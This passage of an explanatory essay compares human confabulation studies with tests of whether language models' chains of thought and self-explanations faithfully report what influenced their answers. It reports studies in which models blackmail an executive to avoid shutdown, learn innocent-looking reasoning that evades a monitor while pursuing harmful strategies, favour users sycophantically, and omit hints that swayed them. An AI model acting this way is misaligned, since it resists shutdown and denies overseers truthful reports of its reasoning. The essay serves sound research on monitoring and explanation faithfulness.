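The first test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning mattered. The answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, with a maximum of 60%. Even in the setting with the most changes, about 40% of answers stayed the same, as we would expect if they were already fixed before the reasoning began.

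The second test uses further training to remove the information in one reasoning step from the model, then checks whether the model's answer changes. For one model, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought that Zaman and Srivastava could test contained a step for which the answer changed. One such step is enough for a chain of thought to pass. Because the model answers without writing any reasoning during the test, the test can show that the model relies on the information in a step, but not that writing the step made any difference.

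Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a group of *k* would mention the hint. When the model was Gemma 3 4B and the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance was close to 90% for groups of 16. They conclude that many explanations that seem unfaithful are really incomplete.

That figure is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose each response has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint:

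chance that at least one of 16 mentions it = 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%

A model could therefore score almost 90% while leaving the hint out of seven in every eight responses, and a user normally sees only one response. Zaman and Srivastava blame tight limits on length, but they tested this by drawing more responses rather than longer ones. Drawing more responses made little difference for the other two kinds of hint, which marked an answer with tags or black squares.

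### How a hint shifts reasoning step by step

There is stronger evidence that a hint can work through reasoning that never mentions it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, some with a professor's wrong answer as a hint. They picked 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give that answer. For each one they chose a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer but did not mention the hint, and then:

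1. They cut the chain of thought off after its first sentence.
2. They gave the model the question without the hint, followed by that sentence as if the model had just written it.
3. They had the model continue from there 100 times and counted how often it gave the hinted answer.
4. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the text. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence seemed to account for most of it. The hint also appeared to make the model reconsider less often, since the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, was 30% rarer when the model had seen a hint.

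Macar and colleagues take this as evidence of "nudged reasoning", in which a hint biases many small decisions as the model writes. The text then leads to the answer, as in thinking aloud, but a reader can't tell what biased the text.

But we would also expect the gradual increase if the model had favoured the hinted answer from the start and built a case for it. A barrister's speech can win over a jury bit by bit, even though the barrister knew before speaking which verdict to ask for. The experiment shows that the text is enough to lead a model without the hint to the wrong answer, but not that the model with the hint needed the text to get there.

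The three-dots test addresses that second question, but a model's response to the dots may be a poor guide to how it uses its own reasoning, because a model wouldn't normally write them. In other experiments, Macar and colleagues found that sentences the model would have been unlikely to write at that point had little effect when inserted, and much less than sentences the model generated there itself.

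Some sentences in a chain of thought seem to have little effect on what the model does. Macar and colleagues studied four models in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The models sometimes wrote things like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", but removing these sentences hardly changed what they did next. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more effect. These results don't rule out self-preservation as a motive, because the threat of shutdown was still in the prompt and could have influenced the models without their writing about it.

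### Nearly the same reasoning for opposite answers

If reasoning produces an answer, we might expect different answers to come with different reasoning. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested this on eight models by showing them documents that contained a wrong answer to a factual question. One prompt presented the document as a source the user had found. Another told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases involving questions about obscure subjects, a model accepted the document's answer under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

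The reasoning in these pairs had an average similarity of 0.784, on a scale where 1 means practically the same content. Pairs that reached the same answer averaged 0.817, and unrelated pairs averaged 0.140. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a document that described Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Under both prompts, the model wrote that Seki was a Japanese astronomer who had helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. It accepted "politician" in one case and rejected it in the other.

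The facts about Seki don't explain why the model changed its answer. However, the answer depended on whether the model trusted the document, and Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts. The models may have given their reason in those phrases. The similarity score also mainly reflects what a text is about, so the arguments of two lawyers on opposite sides of a case could score as very similar. A person who knew a little about Seki might recite the same facts under both prompts and reach different conclusions, because the second prompt gave them a good reason to distrust the document.

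GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning under the two prompts was reliably less similar when its answer changed. Its reasoning tended to include specific facts under the first prompt and expressions of uncertainty under the second. No model had more than 13 pairs in which the answer changed, so the differences between models are uncertain.

### Which human studies apply to which text

Participants in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, the experiments with swapped photographs and the more encouraging studies of attribute weights all reported on their judgments after making them. These studies therefore bear most directly on explanations that a user requests after a model has answered, and on the explanation in a reasoning model's final answer, which the model usually writes after its chain of thought has reached a conclusion.

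Research on thinking aloud is the better comparison for a chain of thought, but only parts of it apply. Duncker's advice about omissions does apply. When a chain of thought leaves out a hint, that is weak evidence that the hint had no effect, and it doesn't prove that the written steps were irrelevant. His confidence in what a report does contain applies less well, because the sentences about survival made so little difference. Developers' training can also shape what models write, which has no real equivalent in these experiments.

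The meta-analysis found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on people's performance, since they could do the task just as well in silence. Models often need the text to do the task, so this result is not evidence that a chain of thought is a neutral record.

Comparing how often people and models mention a cue is also difficult. The students who had learned "ocean-moon" said nothing while they thought of Tide, and explained their answers only afterwards. People who think aloud while answering questions that contain a hint would be a fairer comparison for a model's chain of thought.

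## Where language models differ from people

People and models would still differ in important ways even if they answered the same questions and explained themselves at the same point in the task. Researchers can do things with a model that they can't do with a person, and models learn to explain themselves in a different way. Because of some of these differences, comparing models with people makes the models' explanations look more reliable, or their errors more excusable, than they are. Other differences make the comparison too harsh on models.

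### Running the same case again

A shopper can choose between four pairs of stockings for the first time only once. A model can answer the same prompt 100 times, starting from the same state each time, and then 100 times more with one detail removed. Here is an invented example in which the detail is a hint that the answer is B:

| | Answered B | Answered something else |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 30 | 70 |
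| With the hint | 80 | 20 |

The hint raised the chance of B by about 50 percentage points, but with 100 runs of each version, the true figure could easily be 12 points higher or lower. Every run comes from the same model in the same state, so Smith and Miller's objection to group averages doesn't apply here, and the difference measures the hint's influence in this one case.

The test still doesn't show which of the 80 B answers depended on the hint. About 30 would have been B anyway, so at least 50 depended on it. Suppose 20 of the 80 explanations credit the hint. Even if all 20 of those answers depended on it, the acknowledgement rate is at most 40% (20 ÷ 50). One could also argue that all 80 explanations should mention the hint, because it made B more likely in every run.

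If the answer is a single word, researchers may not need repeated runs, because they can look up the probability the model gives each word. Christian and Mazor did this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* and found biases in single cases that an average would hide. In one scenario about a scholarship, GPT-4.1's odds of saying "yes" were about twice as high for men as for women. When they asked the model what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, the odds were about seven times as high for women as for men.

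Removing one detail can change others. To hide a person's gender, Christian and Mazor had to replace "he" and "she" with "they", and a model might react to the new wording as well as to the missing information.

Because a model can be asked the same question many times, the evidence against its explanations can be much stronger than the evidence against people's. Up to four in five of the shoppers could have been right to deny a position effect, whereas a model that denied the hint's influence in all 80 answers would be wrong at least 50 times. Saying that people have been shown to fail in the same way is therefore too lenient on models. However, many cue tests lose this advantage because they run each version of a question only once.

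### Asking a copy that doesn't know

Christian and Mazor cite research on hindsight bias showing that people misjudge what they would have believed before learning a fact, even when researchers pay them to ignore it.

Models also have difficulty answering as if they had not seen something. Christian and Mazor showed GPT-4.1 a scenario that stated someone's race and gender, then, in the same conversation, gave it a version without those details and told it to consider only that version. Differences between groups were no longer detectable, but the instruction moved the model's answers even further from those it gave when it had never seen the details. An employer who reads a full application and then a copy with the name blacked out may have a similar problem.

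A model, unlike the employer, can consult a copy of itself that never saw the name. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model a tool that sent a question to a fresh copy of the same model. GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35% when asked what it would have decided without knowing them. It never stated the person's race or gender to the copy, but pronouns revealed the gender in 33% of its requests in the first condition and 18% in the second.

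The researchers then gave the models answers from copies that had received properly edited questions. Both models usually adopted these answers, and their decisions no longer significantly favoured any group.

A model can give the applications without names to a copy of itself to see what the same decision-maker would have done, whereas an employer who asks a colleague learns what the colleague thinks. This isn't introspection, because an outsider could observe the same behaviour. But the model could use the result to check an explanation as well as a decision. If several copies answer differently from the model when a hint is removed, the model has good reason to say that the hint mattered.

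Without such a tool, a model is in much the same position as a person, and it would be unfair to expect it to know what it would have answered. But if a developer could easily provide the tool, the fact that people can't forget what they know is a poor excuse.

### Where models get their explanations

People get many of their causal theories from their culture, and models can absorb the same theories from human writing. That writing also includes examples of introspection. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that these examples give models "a playbook for acting like introspective agents", whether or not they can introspect.

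The shared theories people use to explain their choices were developed to describe people, so someone who relies on one is at least applying it to the right kind of creature. A model may work quite differently, as it did in the addition example. If people and models both rely on human causal theories, models' explanations should be wrong more often, so in this respect comparing models with people makes models look too good. The exceptions would be tasks where models have picked up human habits of judgment along with the explanations.

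Developers then reward models for responses that annotators prefer. The annotators can't see what caused an answer, so a made-up reason that sounds right may earn as much reward as a true one.

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* shows that a model's reports about itself can depend on what it is led to expect. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. Each time they used a tool, they rated their own strain from 1 to 7. One tool was described as resetting the model to a neutral state but did nothing. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, while a tool for checking the system's status led to smaller reductions or none. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even when the models were told to ignore such descriptions.

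The ratings seem to come from a causal theory that resets help. But the description may have changed whatever internal state the ratings reflect, much as a placebo can relieve pain. The ratings would then be accurate reports of that state, though still useless as a sign of progress on the task.

Training can also make reasoning text more informative. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3. Part of the difference may be because reasoning models write more and so have more chances to mention a hint. Tanneru and colleagues partly succeeded in training models to give faithful reasoning, but on complex problems the models often went back to plausible explanations that did not reflect the real cause.

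Other training makes the text less informative. Barez and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues, who rewarded models partly for reasoning that passed a monitor's check. The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies.

Training can raise or lower how often a model acknowledges a cue, so a rate measured on one model may not apply to its successor. How often people mention a cue is unlikely to change as quickly. Comparing people with an old model may therefore underrate or overrate current models, depending on how their training has changed.

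### Planting a thought

As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Researchers can read the activations to find out whether they contain some piece of information, for example by training a simple classifier to detect whether the model has seen a hint. They can also alter the activations and see how the output changes, which can show whether the output depends on that information.

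Lindsey used this second method to test whether Claude models can detect a change in their own activations:

1. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when asked about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The remaining pattern represents the concept of bread.
2. The prompt told the model that a researcher could plant "thoughts" in its activations and would do so in half of the trials.
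3. Lindsey added the pattern to the activations in some trials and not in others, and asked whether the model detected a planted thought and what it was about.
4. The model succeeded only if it reported a thought before mentioning the word, and then identified it correctly. Otherwise, it could have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without a planted thought, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one. In one failed trial, Lindsey planted "ocean" and the model said it had detected nothing, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

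In another experiment, similar to the one with swapped photographs, Lindsey replaced a model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in its activations from before the reply, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Planting an unrelated concept, or planting "bread" only after the reply, did not have the same effect. So the model seems to have checked the word against traces of its earlier activations, and not only against the text it could reread.

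These abilities depend partly on training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected planted concepts best when acting as the assistant they were trained to be. They conclude that this later training brings out the ability more than the initial learning from text does. Training may therefore produce some accurate self-reports as well as plausible stories.

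Language models often detect that a concept has been planted in them but misidentify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted 821 concepts in two very large open-weight models. When they altered the most effective layer, Qwen3-235B reported a planted thought 54% of the time. It named the right concept at most 14% of the time, whichever layer they altered, and three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple".

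Some of these detections may not have been real. With one of the settings that worked well, the altered Qwen model also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported planted thoughts more often than this, so a general tendency to say yes probably doesn't explain the whole result.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this pattern to Nisbett and Wilson's account because the model does detect something but then makes up the details. The resemblance is only partial, because Nisbett and Wilson thought people know the content, and these models often got it wrong.

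Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no such ability in eight smaller models. Ferrara altered the models' activations in several ways, most of them unlike planting a concept, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones no better than chance. The activations did contain the information, since simple classifiers that read them in two of the models were right 95.8% and 75.0% of the time. A version of one of these models, trained for this purpose, correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs in a test. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) also reports that a model with 7 billion parameters learned to name planted concepts it had not seen in training.

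Ferrara points out that no experimenter can set a specific internal representation in a person and then ask about it, so we don't know how well people would do on such a test. Models also encounter nothing like a planted thought in ordinary use. It would therefore be too harsh to compare a model's 20% on this test with people's everyday self-knowledge. Because the test differs so much from ordinary use, a model that detects planted thoughts may still not know why it approved a loan.

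### Identifying a thought doesn't explain a decision

If a model's own explanations are unreliable, researchers might try translating its activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into a short English description, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewarded descriptions that allowed an accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

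*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement of the method, says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". Šekrst and Geld warn that readers may take the descriptions as testimony about why a model acted. They argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining what the activation does. Suppose a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the second could be false without lowering the score.

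A result from the original research supports them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Deleting true claims did the most damage on average, followed by false claims on a related subject and then false claims on an unrelated one. A false claim on roughly the right topic can therefore help to identify an activation. The researchers did not test claims about what the model was doing with the information, which matter most for explaining a decision.

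Altering an activation is a better test of such claims. Šekrst and Geld describe an earlier study in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the model's internal pattern for Texas with one for California, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This supports the explanation that the model reached "Austin" by first identifying the state as Texas.

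Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did similar checks. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the description suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and used the difference to alter the model. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as they had predicted. They also advise reading the descriptions for general themes and confirming them by other methods, so Šekrst and Geld's objection applies mainly to people who skip the confirmation.

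Descriptions are hardest to confirm where confirmation would be most useful, such as when researchers want to know whether a model secretly believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that when they made prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less often. This shows that something in the model responds to how realistic a prompt is, but Šekrst and Geld point out that it may not be a belief about being tested.

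A description might show that a model represented an applicant's religion while evaluating a loan application, but that wouldn't show that religion changed the decision. To test that, researchers need to remove or alter the mention of religion, or the model's representation of it.

### Not knowing, not mentioning and deceiving

An explanation that omits an influential cue can arise in three ways. The speaker may not know that the cue mattered, may know but not mention it, or may hide it to make the listener believe something false. Only the first is confabulation. These possibilities call for different evidence in people and in models:

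| | Evidence in a person | Evidence in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | Gives the same wrong account in private and when accuracy pays, and is surprised by the truth | Gives the same wrong account however researchers ask and whatever it stands to gain |
| Not mentioning | Names the cue when asked, but does not name cues that had no effect | Does the same, with reruns to confirm which cues had an effect |
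| Deceiving | Admits the influence to a friend but hides it from someone who would disapprove | Hides the influence when a monitor might penalise it, but reports it otherwise |

Surprise is useful evidence only in people, because a model can write a surprised reply regardless of what information it had. A model's activations can provide evidence, but finding information in them does not prove that the model could have reported it. In Ferrara's experiment, a classifier could detect changes that the models' answers never reflected. Before the extra training, the models seem to have lacked access to this information rather than hidden it. Similarly, a person's pupils might react to a swapped photograph that the person hasn't consciously noticed.

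Changing the prompt can be enough to make a model report what it otherwise denies. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that usually denied that anyone had planted a concept in it. Its middle layers showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

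The model therefore had usable information when it denied detecting anything. It may have learned in training that AI systems are supposed to say they have no thoughts to inspect, so the denial was not necessarily deceptive. Lindsey similarly found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective tasks, and that versions trained not to refuse requests did better.

Christian and Mazor claim that GPT-4.1 sometimes knowingly favoured the user in disputes between the user and someone else. They asked it to take sides and gave it the verdict of a copy that did not know which person was the user. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% of the time when the copy did not.

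But the model may have leaned towards the user without registering why, and so found the copy's verdict more convincing when it matched that leaning. A manager who takes advice mainly when it matches their first impression is not necessarily dishonest. It would be better evidence of knowing bias if a model changed its verdict, or its reason for it, when told that the user would never see its answer.

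The models in Baker and colleagues' study come closest to deception, because their reasoning became misleading in response to a monitor. But training may have rewarded harmless-sounding text without giving the models any intention to mislead. The danger is much the same either way for someone relying on the text to catch harmful behaviour.

Most cue tests count only how often an explanation mentions the cue, so a low rate could mean any of the three. Calling every omission confabulation would excuse models that were trained to leave out a cue they could have reported, while calling every omission a lie would wrongly blame models that had no access to that information when explaining their answers.

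## Whether people set a fair standard for models

Researchers could use human figures to judge whether models explain themselves worse than people do, which calls for testing both on the same task. The figures could also help them judge whether a model's explanations are good enough for a particular use, though here they may not matter much. If loan officers and a model both failed to mention the influence of an applicant's religion half the time, the model would be no worse than the people, but a regulator could reasonably reject both.

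The third is whether an omission is surprising. The human experiments show that honest people don't always name what swayed them, since the students who had learned "ocean-moon" had no obvious reason to hide it. An unmentioned hint is therefore not necessarily a sign of deception. But tests of similar models give a better idea of how often to expect an omission. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that open-weight reasoning models left out hints that had influenced them in about two-thirds of their answers, but in only about one in eight of their chains of thought.

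### The case for a single standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that algorithms are held to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge's stated reasons for a sentence do not reveal the mental process behind it. If no precedent supports the outcome a judge thinks fair, the judge may look for a justification afterwards. Appeals catch only some of this, because higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable.

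They conclude that an algorithm's decisions should come with the kind of reasons people give, such as which factors counted most, and that regulators should not usually demand to know how the algorithm works internally. In one of their examples, a driver is told that they would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if they had done no more than 10% of their driving at night. Whether a person or a machine makes a decision, the amount of checking should depend on the stakes, so parole decisions need more checking than web search rankings.

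This is a better argument about the form of explanations than about their accuracy. A regulator can excuse a lender from describing every calculation in a neural network and still require the lender's reasons to be true. Cue tests check the reasons without looking inside the model. Most of the explanations that Zerilli and colleagues recommend also come from querying an algorithm and measuring how its output changes. The insurer's statement about night driving is one example, and anyone with access to the algorithm could check it. A language model that explains its own decision may not have measured anything, so their proposal offers little support for accepting a chain of thought without checking it.

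Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people ask more of algorithms because they mistakenly believe they understand how other people decide. This explanation may be right. Correcting the mistake could be a reason to demand less from algorithms, but it could equally be a reason to demand more from judges and recruiters.

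### Reasons to ask more of models

The philosopher Scott Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if algorithms are as transparent as people, human thought processes are relatively stable, similar from person to person and safe, whereas AI systems change quickly and differ widely. A manager who hears a vague explanation from a colleague can fill in the gaps from long experience of people. Doing the same with a model could mislead the manager, because several of the biases Kraishan tested ran in the opposite direction to people's, and an update reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the bottom row of a shop page.

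Hill's claim about safety is less convincing. Hill mainly means that no human decision-maker would destroy humanity by following an instruction in a bizarre way, which is a low standard. Zerilli and colleagues could also accept much of the argument, because they already want stricter checks where a bad decision would do more harm.

A model's errors also repeat. Suppose each loan officer would turn down 10% of good applicants for an irrelevant reason, and different officers have unrelated quirks. A good applicant who tries three officers has a 0.1% chance of being turned down by all three for such reasons. If the officers all rely on the same model, and it responds the same way each time, the chance is 10%. Zerilli and colleagues reply to a similar point that a supreme court's decisions also affect everyone in a country, so wide influence justifies a higher standard for people too. That seems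 right, but few people make millions of routine decisions, so in practice the higher standard would apply mainly to models. Repetition also has an advantage, because one thorough test of a model is informative about all its users' decisions, while testing one loan officer reveals little about the next.

People may also feel bound by the reasons they give. A recruiter who rejects one applicant for lack of experience can expect criticism for hiring someone equally inexperienced the next day, so even an invented reason can become a true description of how the recruiter decides. Strandberg and colleagues found some evidence of this by misleading participants about which political view they had supported. The resulting change in attitude persisted a week later, especially among participants who had given reasons for the view they were told they had supported.

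A model usually starts a new conversation with no record of the reasons it gave in the last one. Mayne and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. The students in Uhlmann and colleagues' study were far more consistent when they judged two trolley stories in turn, but they could remember their first verdict. GPT-5.2 might have been just as consistent if it had seen both cases in one conversation.

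Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models to a higher standard than people:

- In critical fields, other evidence such as official documents is available to check what people say.
- Training can teach a model to hide its objectives, deliberately or by accident, whereas people do not normally receive such training.
- Researchers may inspect a model's activations, but law and morality restrict how far anyone may inspect a person's thoughts.

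The third reason depends on methods that are still unreliable, as shown by how hard it is to confirm descriptions of activations. The first reason is the most practical because it concerns what institutions can do now.

### Checking decisions without asking for reasons

Employers can discriminate without admitting it or even knowing it, so researchers often test their decisions directly. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, randomly assigning each a white-sounding or Black-sounding name. Employers responded to 9.65% of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names.

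The result does not depend on what the employers said about their reasons. But it is an average, so it doesn't show which employers discriminated, and an audit like this can detect only the influences that researchers think to vary. Models are easier to audit because researchers can submit the same application many times, changing only the name.

Audits can't do everything an explanation does. A rejected applicant may want to know what to change, and an auditor may need an honest explanation to know which factor to test. But an explanation from a loan officer or a model isn't enough to determine whether a lender discriminates.

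Institutions also use committees and appeals, which force people to defend their reasons. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this always makes the reasons better. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let someone push into a photocopier queue if the person said "because I have to make copies", even though this doesn't explain why the person should go first.

Researchers sometimes rely on a chain of thought without any such checks. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought, and it judged that 21.7% contained a method or safety argument that would fail if the text did not reflect the model's actual reasoning. That share is probably too high, because a human reader who checked a random sample of 100 papers disagreed with this label for 10, nearly half of the roughly 22 expected to have it. Barez and colleagues checked papers from high-stakes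 fields more carefully, and 14 of the 35 on medical AI relied on chain of thought in this way.

How much error is tolerable still depends on the use. A developer training a reward model, which learns to score responses from annotators' choices, needs to know how many wrong labels it can tolerate. Wu swapped labels at random and found that the difference between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for one reward model and 33% for another. Even if a reward model can tolerate 16% wrong labels, a hospital could hardly accept false explanations for that share of its diagnoses.

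### What readers take from an explanation

An explanation may also fail because readers misunderstand it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of a model's reasoning affect what it writes next. They used simple maths problems solved by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. For each question, they marked one sentence of the reasoning as the target and four earlier sentences as options. Only one of the four, when removed, made the model write a substantially different target sentence.

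The 80 participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Neither spending longer on a question nor experience with AI helped. The most popular choice was right on 40% of the 50 questions.

One example suggests why the task was so hard. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence says that each sprint is 60 metres. Many readers would pick the earlier sentence giving the distance, but removing it made little difference, presumably because the distance was also in the problem. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model began to write about what it should find first. A reader who chose the sentence about distance would be wrong about what influenced the next line but could still understand how the model solved the problem.

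Accuracy was also higher for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (37.8%) than for Qwen3-32B's (20.9%). The second figure is below chance, so readers' ordinary assumptions may have led them away from the right sentence. Levy and colleagues didn't give participants transcripts of people thinking aloud, so their results don't show that models' reasoning is harder to interpret than people's.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests explanations in a setting closer to ordinary use. Participants predicted how a model would answer a follow-up question, then predicted again after reading its explanation of an earlier answer. An explanation could help if it stated a criterion that the model also applied to the follow-up question, but a persuasive explanation irrelevant to that question could lead people to abandon a correct prediction. A developer deciding whether explanations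 are good enough for users would learn more from a test like this than from knowing how often people confabulate.

### How the choice of cases affects the baseline

Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results should overstate how often people are wrong in general. But they predicted which stimuli would matter no better than their participants did, so the overstatement may be smaller than expected, though nobody can say by how much. Studies of attribute weights probably understate how often people are wrong, because they tested favourable cases.

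The earlier experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed present another difficulty. In most of them, the researchers changed people's behaviour without changing what people said about their feelings. In one, some participants were given a poor reason to accept more electric shocks and others a good reason. Those given the poor reason reacted less to the shocks and learned faster, but did not report significantly less pain. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know whether the people whose behaviour changed most also changed their reports most. Few studies had published this correlation, so they asked the researchers for it. Only three still had the data, and all three correlations were close to zero. Nisbett and Wilson assumed that the unpublished correlations were not positive either, which is plausible but rests on missing results.

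Hint tests select cases differently, by counting only answers that changed. They leave out cases where a hint reinforced the model's answer, and cases where the model says a hint influenced it when the hint had no effect. The mix of hints among the counted cases can also shift as models improve. In the August 2026 repeat of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever followed a user's wrong suggestion, but it followed leaked grading code much more often.

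Suppose a model acknowledges the hint in 50% of the answers changed by a user's suggestion and in 80% of those changed by grading code. If each kind of hint changes 50 answers, the overall acknowledgement rate is 65%. A newer model that is no more open about either kind of hint would have an overall rate of 77% if suggestions changed 10 of its answers and grading code changed 90. Mayne and colleagues make the broader criticism that tests which depend on misleading a model become less informative as models get harder to mislead.

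### The nearest human and model figures

No published study appears to have given people the hint tests that researchers use on models. The table compares the closest available figures. In the last four columns, the entry for people comes before the entry for models.

| People | Models | Cue | Question | Timing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nisbett and Wilson's students almost never mentioned the word pairs unprompted | Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answer | Remembered word pair / hint in the prompt | Why they gave the answer / none about reasons | After answering / while answering | Any mention, all answers / reliance on the hint, changed answers only |
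| About a third of the same students said the pairs had probably affected them | Mehta's models admitted an influence in about 17% of cases | Remembered word pair / hint still visible | About the pairs / about noticing hints and being influenced | After answering / after answering | All students / only cases where a model silently followed a hint |
| Slightly under a third of Maier's participants credited the moving cord | Rates in *Lie to Me* were 39.7% to 89.9% | Helpful movement / written hint to a wrong answer | Persistent questioning / none about the hint | After solving the puzzle / while answering | What people said / another model's judgment |
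| Wu's annotators missed 91% of swaps | DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of false accounts, or 51.7% without its reasons | Swapped response / user's false claim | Justify the choice / justify the choice | After choosing / after choosing | Failure to object / agreement with the claim |
| Reported and fitted weights for homes correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 | GPT-4o's correlated at 0.54 before practice | Attributes in view / preferences learned in training | Importance of each attribute / the same | After 100 choices / in a separate conversation | Average of individual correlations / one correlation for all characters |

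Differences in study design could explain why models appear to do better than people with swapped choices and worse with attribute weights when the table's last four columns are ignored. Removing DeepSeek-R1's reasons from the conversation changed its result by 50 percentage points, more than many of the gaps between people and models. The table omits anchoring because there is no rate for models to compare with the human one.

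### A matched experiment

Giving people and models the same questions is practical. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on one set of causal reasoning problems. A second group of people saw the same problems twice and tended to repeat their mistakes, sometimes justifying them. But these experiments did not plant a cue and ask whether it had mattered. A study that did could work like this:

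1. Show people and models pairs of responses to a question and ask which is better. Choose the pairs at random, not because anyone expects errors.
2. Add a one-sentence cue to some pairs. *The Silent Judge* (2025) gave models cues such as "Response 1 was written by a human author", which would make equal sense to people.
3. Use earlier tests to find a working cue, which shifts the choices of both people and models, and an inert cue, which shifts neither but sounds just as likely to matter.
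4. Assign people at random to see no cue, the working cue or the inert cue. Give models the same versions in fresh conversations.
5. Have half the people think aloud and the other half explain their choices afterwards. Compare the first group with models' chains of thought and the second with explanations that models give after choosing.
6. Once they have given these reports, ask everyone directly whether the cue influenced them. Keep the pair and the cue in view, since a model can reread its prompt.
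7. Show observers the pair, the cue and the choice, but not the explanation, and ask whether the cue mattered.

The same people should score all the explanations by the same rules, without being told which came from models. They should record separately whether each explanation mentions the cue and whether it cites the cue as an influence on the choice.

The inert cue provides a measure of false claims. Here are invented results for one pair, with 200 people in each group:

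| | Chose the response the cue favoured | Of these, credited the cue |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 100 | Not applicable |
| Inert cue | 100 | 20 |
| Working cue | 140 | 50 |

The working cue influenced an estimated 40 people, yet 50 credited it, for an awareness ratio of 125%. With the inert cue, 20% of those who chose the favoured response credited it wrongly. If the same share of the 100 people who would have chosen that response anyway wrongly credited the working cue, they account for 20 of the 50 claims:

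corrected awareness ratio = (50 − 20) ÷ (140 − 100) = 75%

This correction works only if people are equally ready to credit either cue, so the inert cue must sound as plausible as the other. The estimate of 40 could easily be off by nearly 20 in either direction, so the study would need many pairs. Accurate reports would still not be evidence of privileged access if the observers did equally well.

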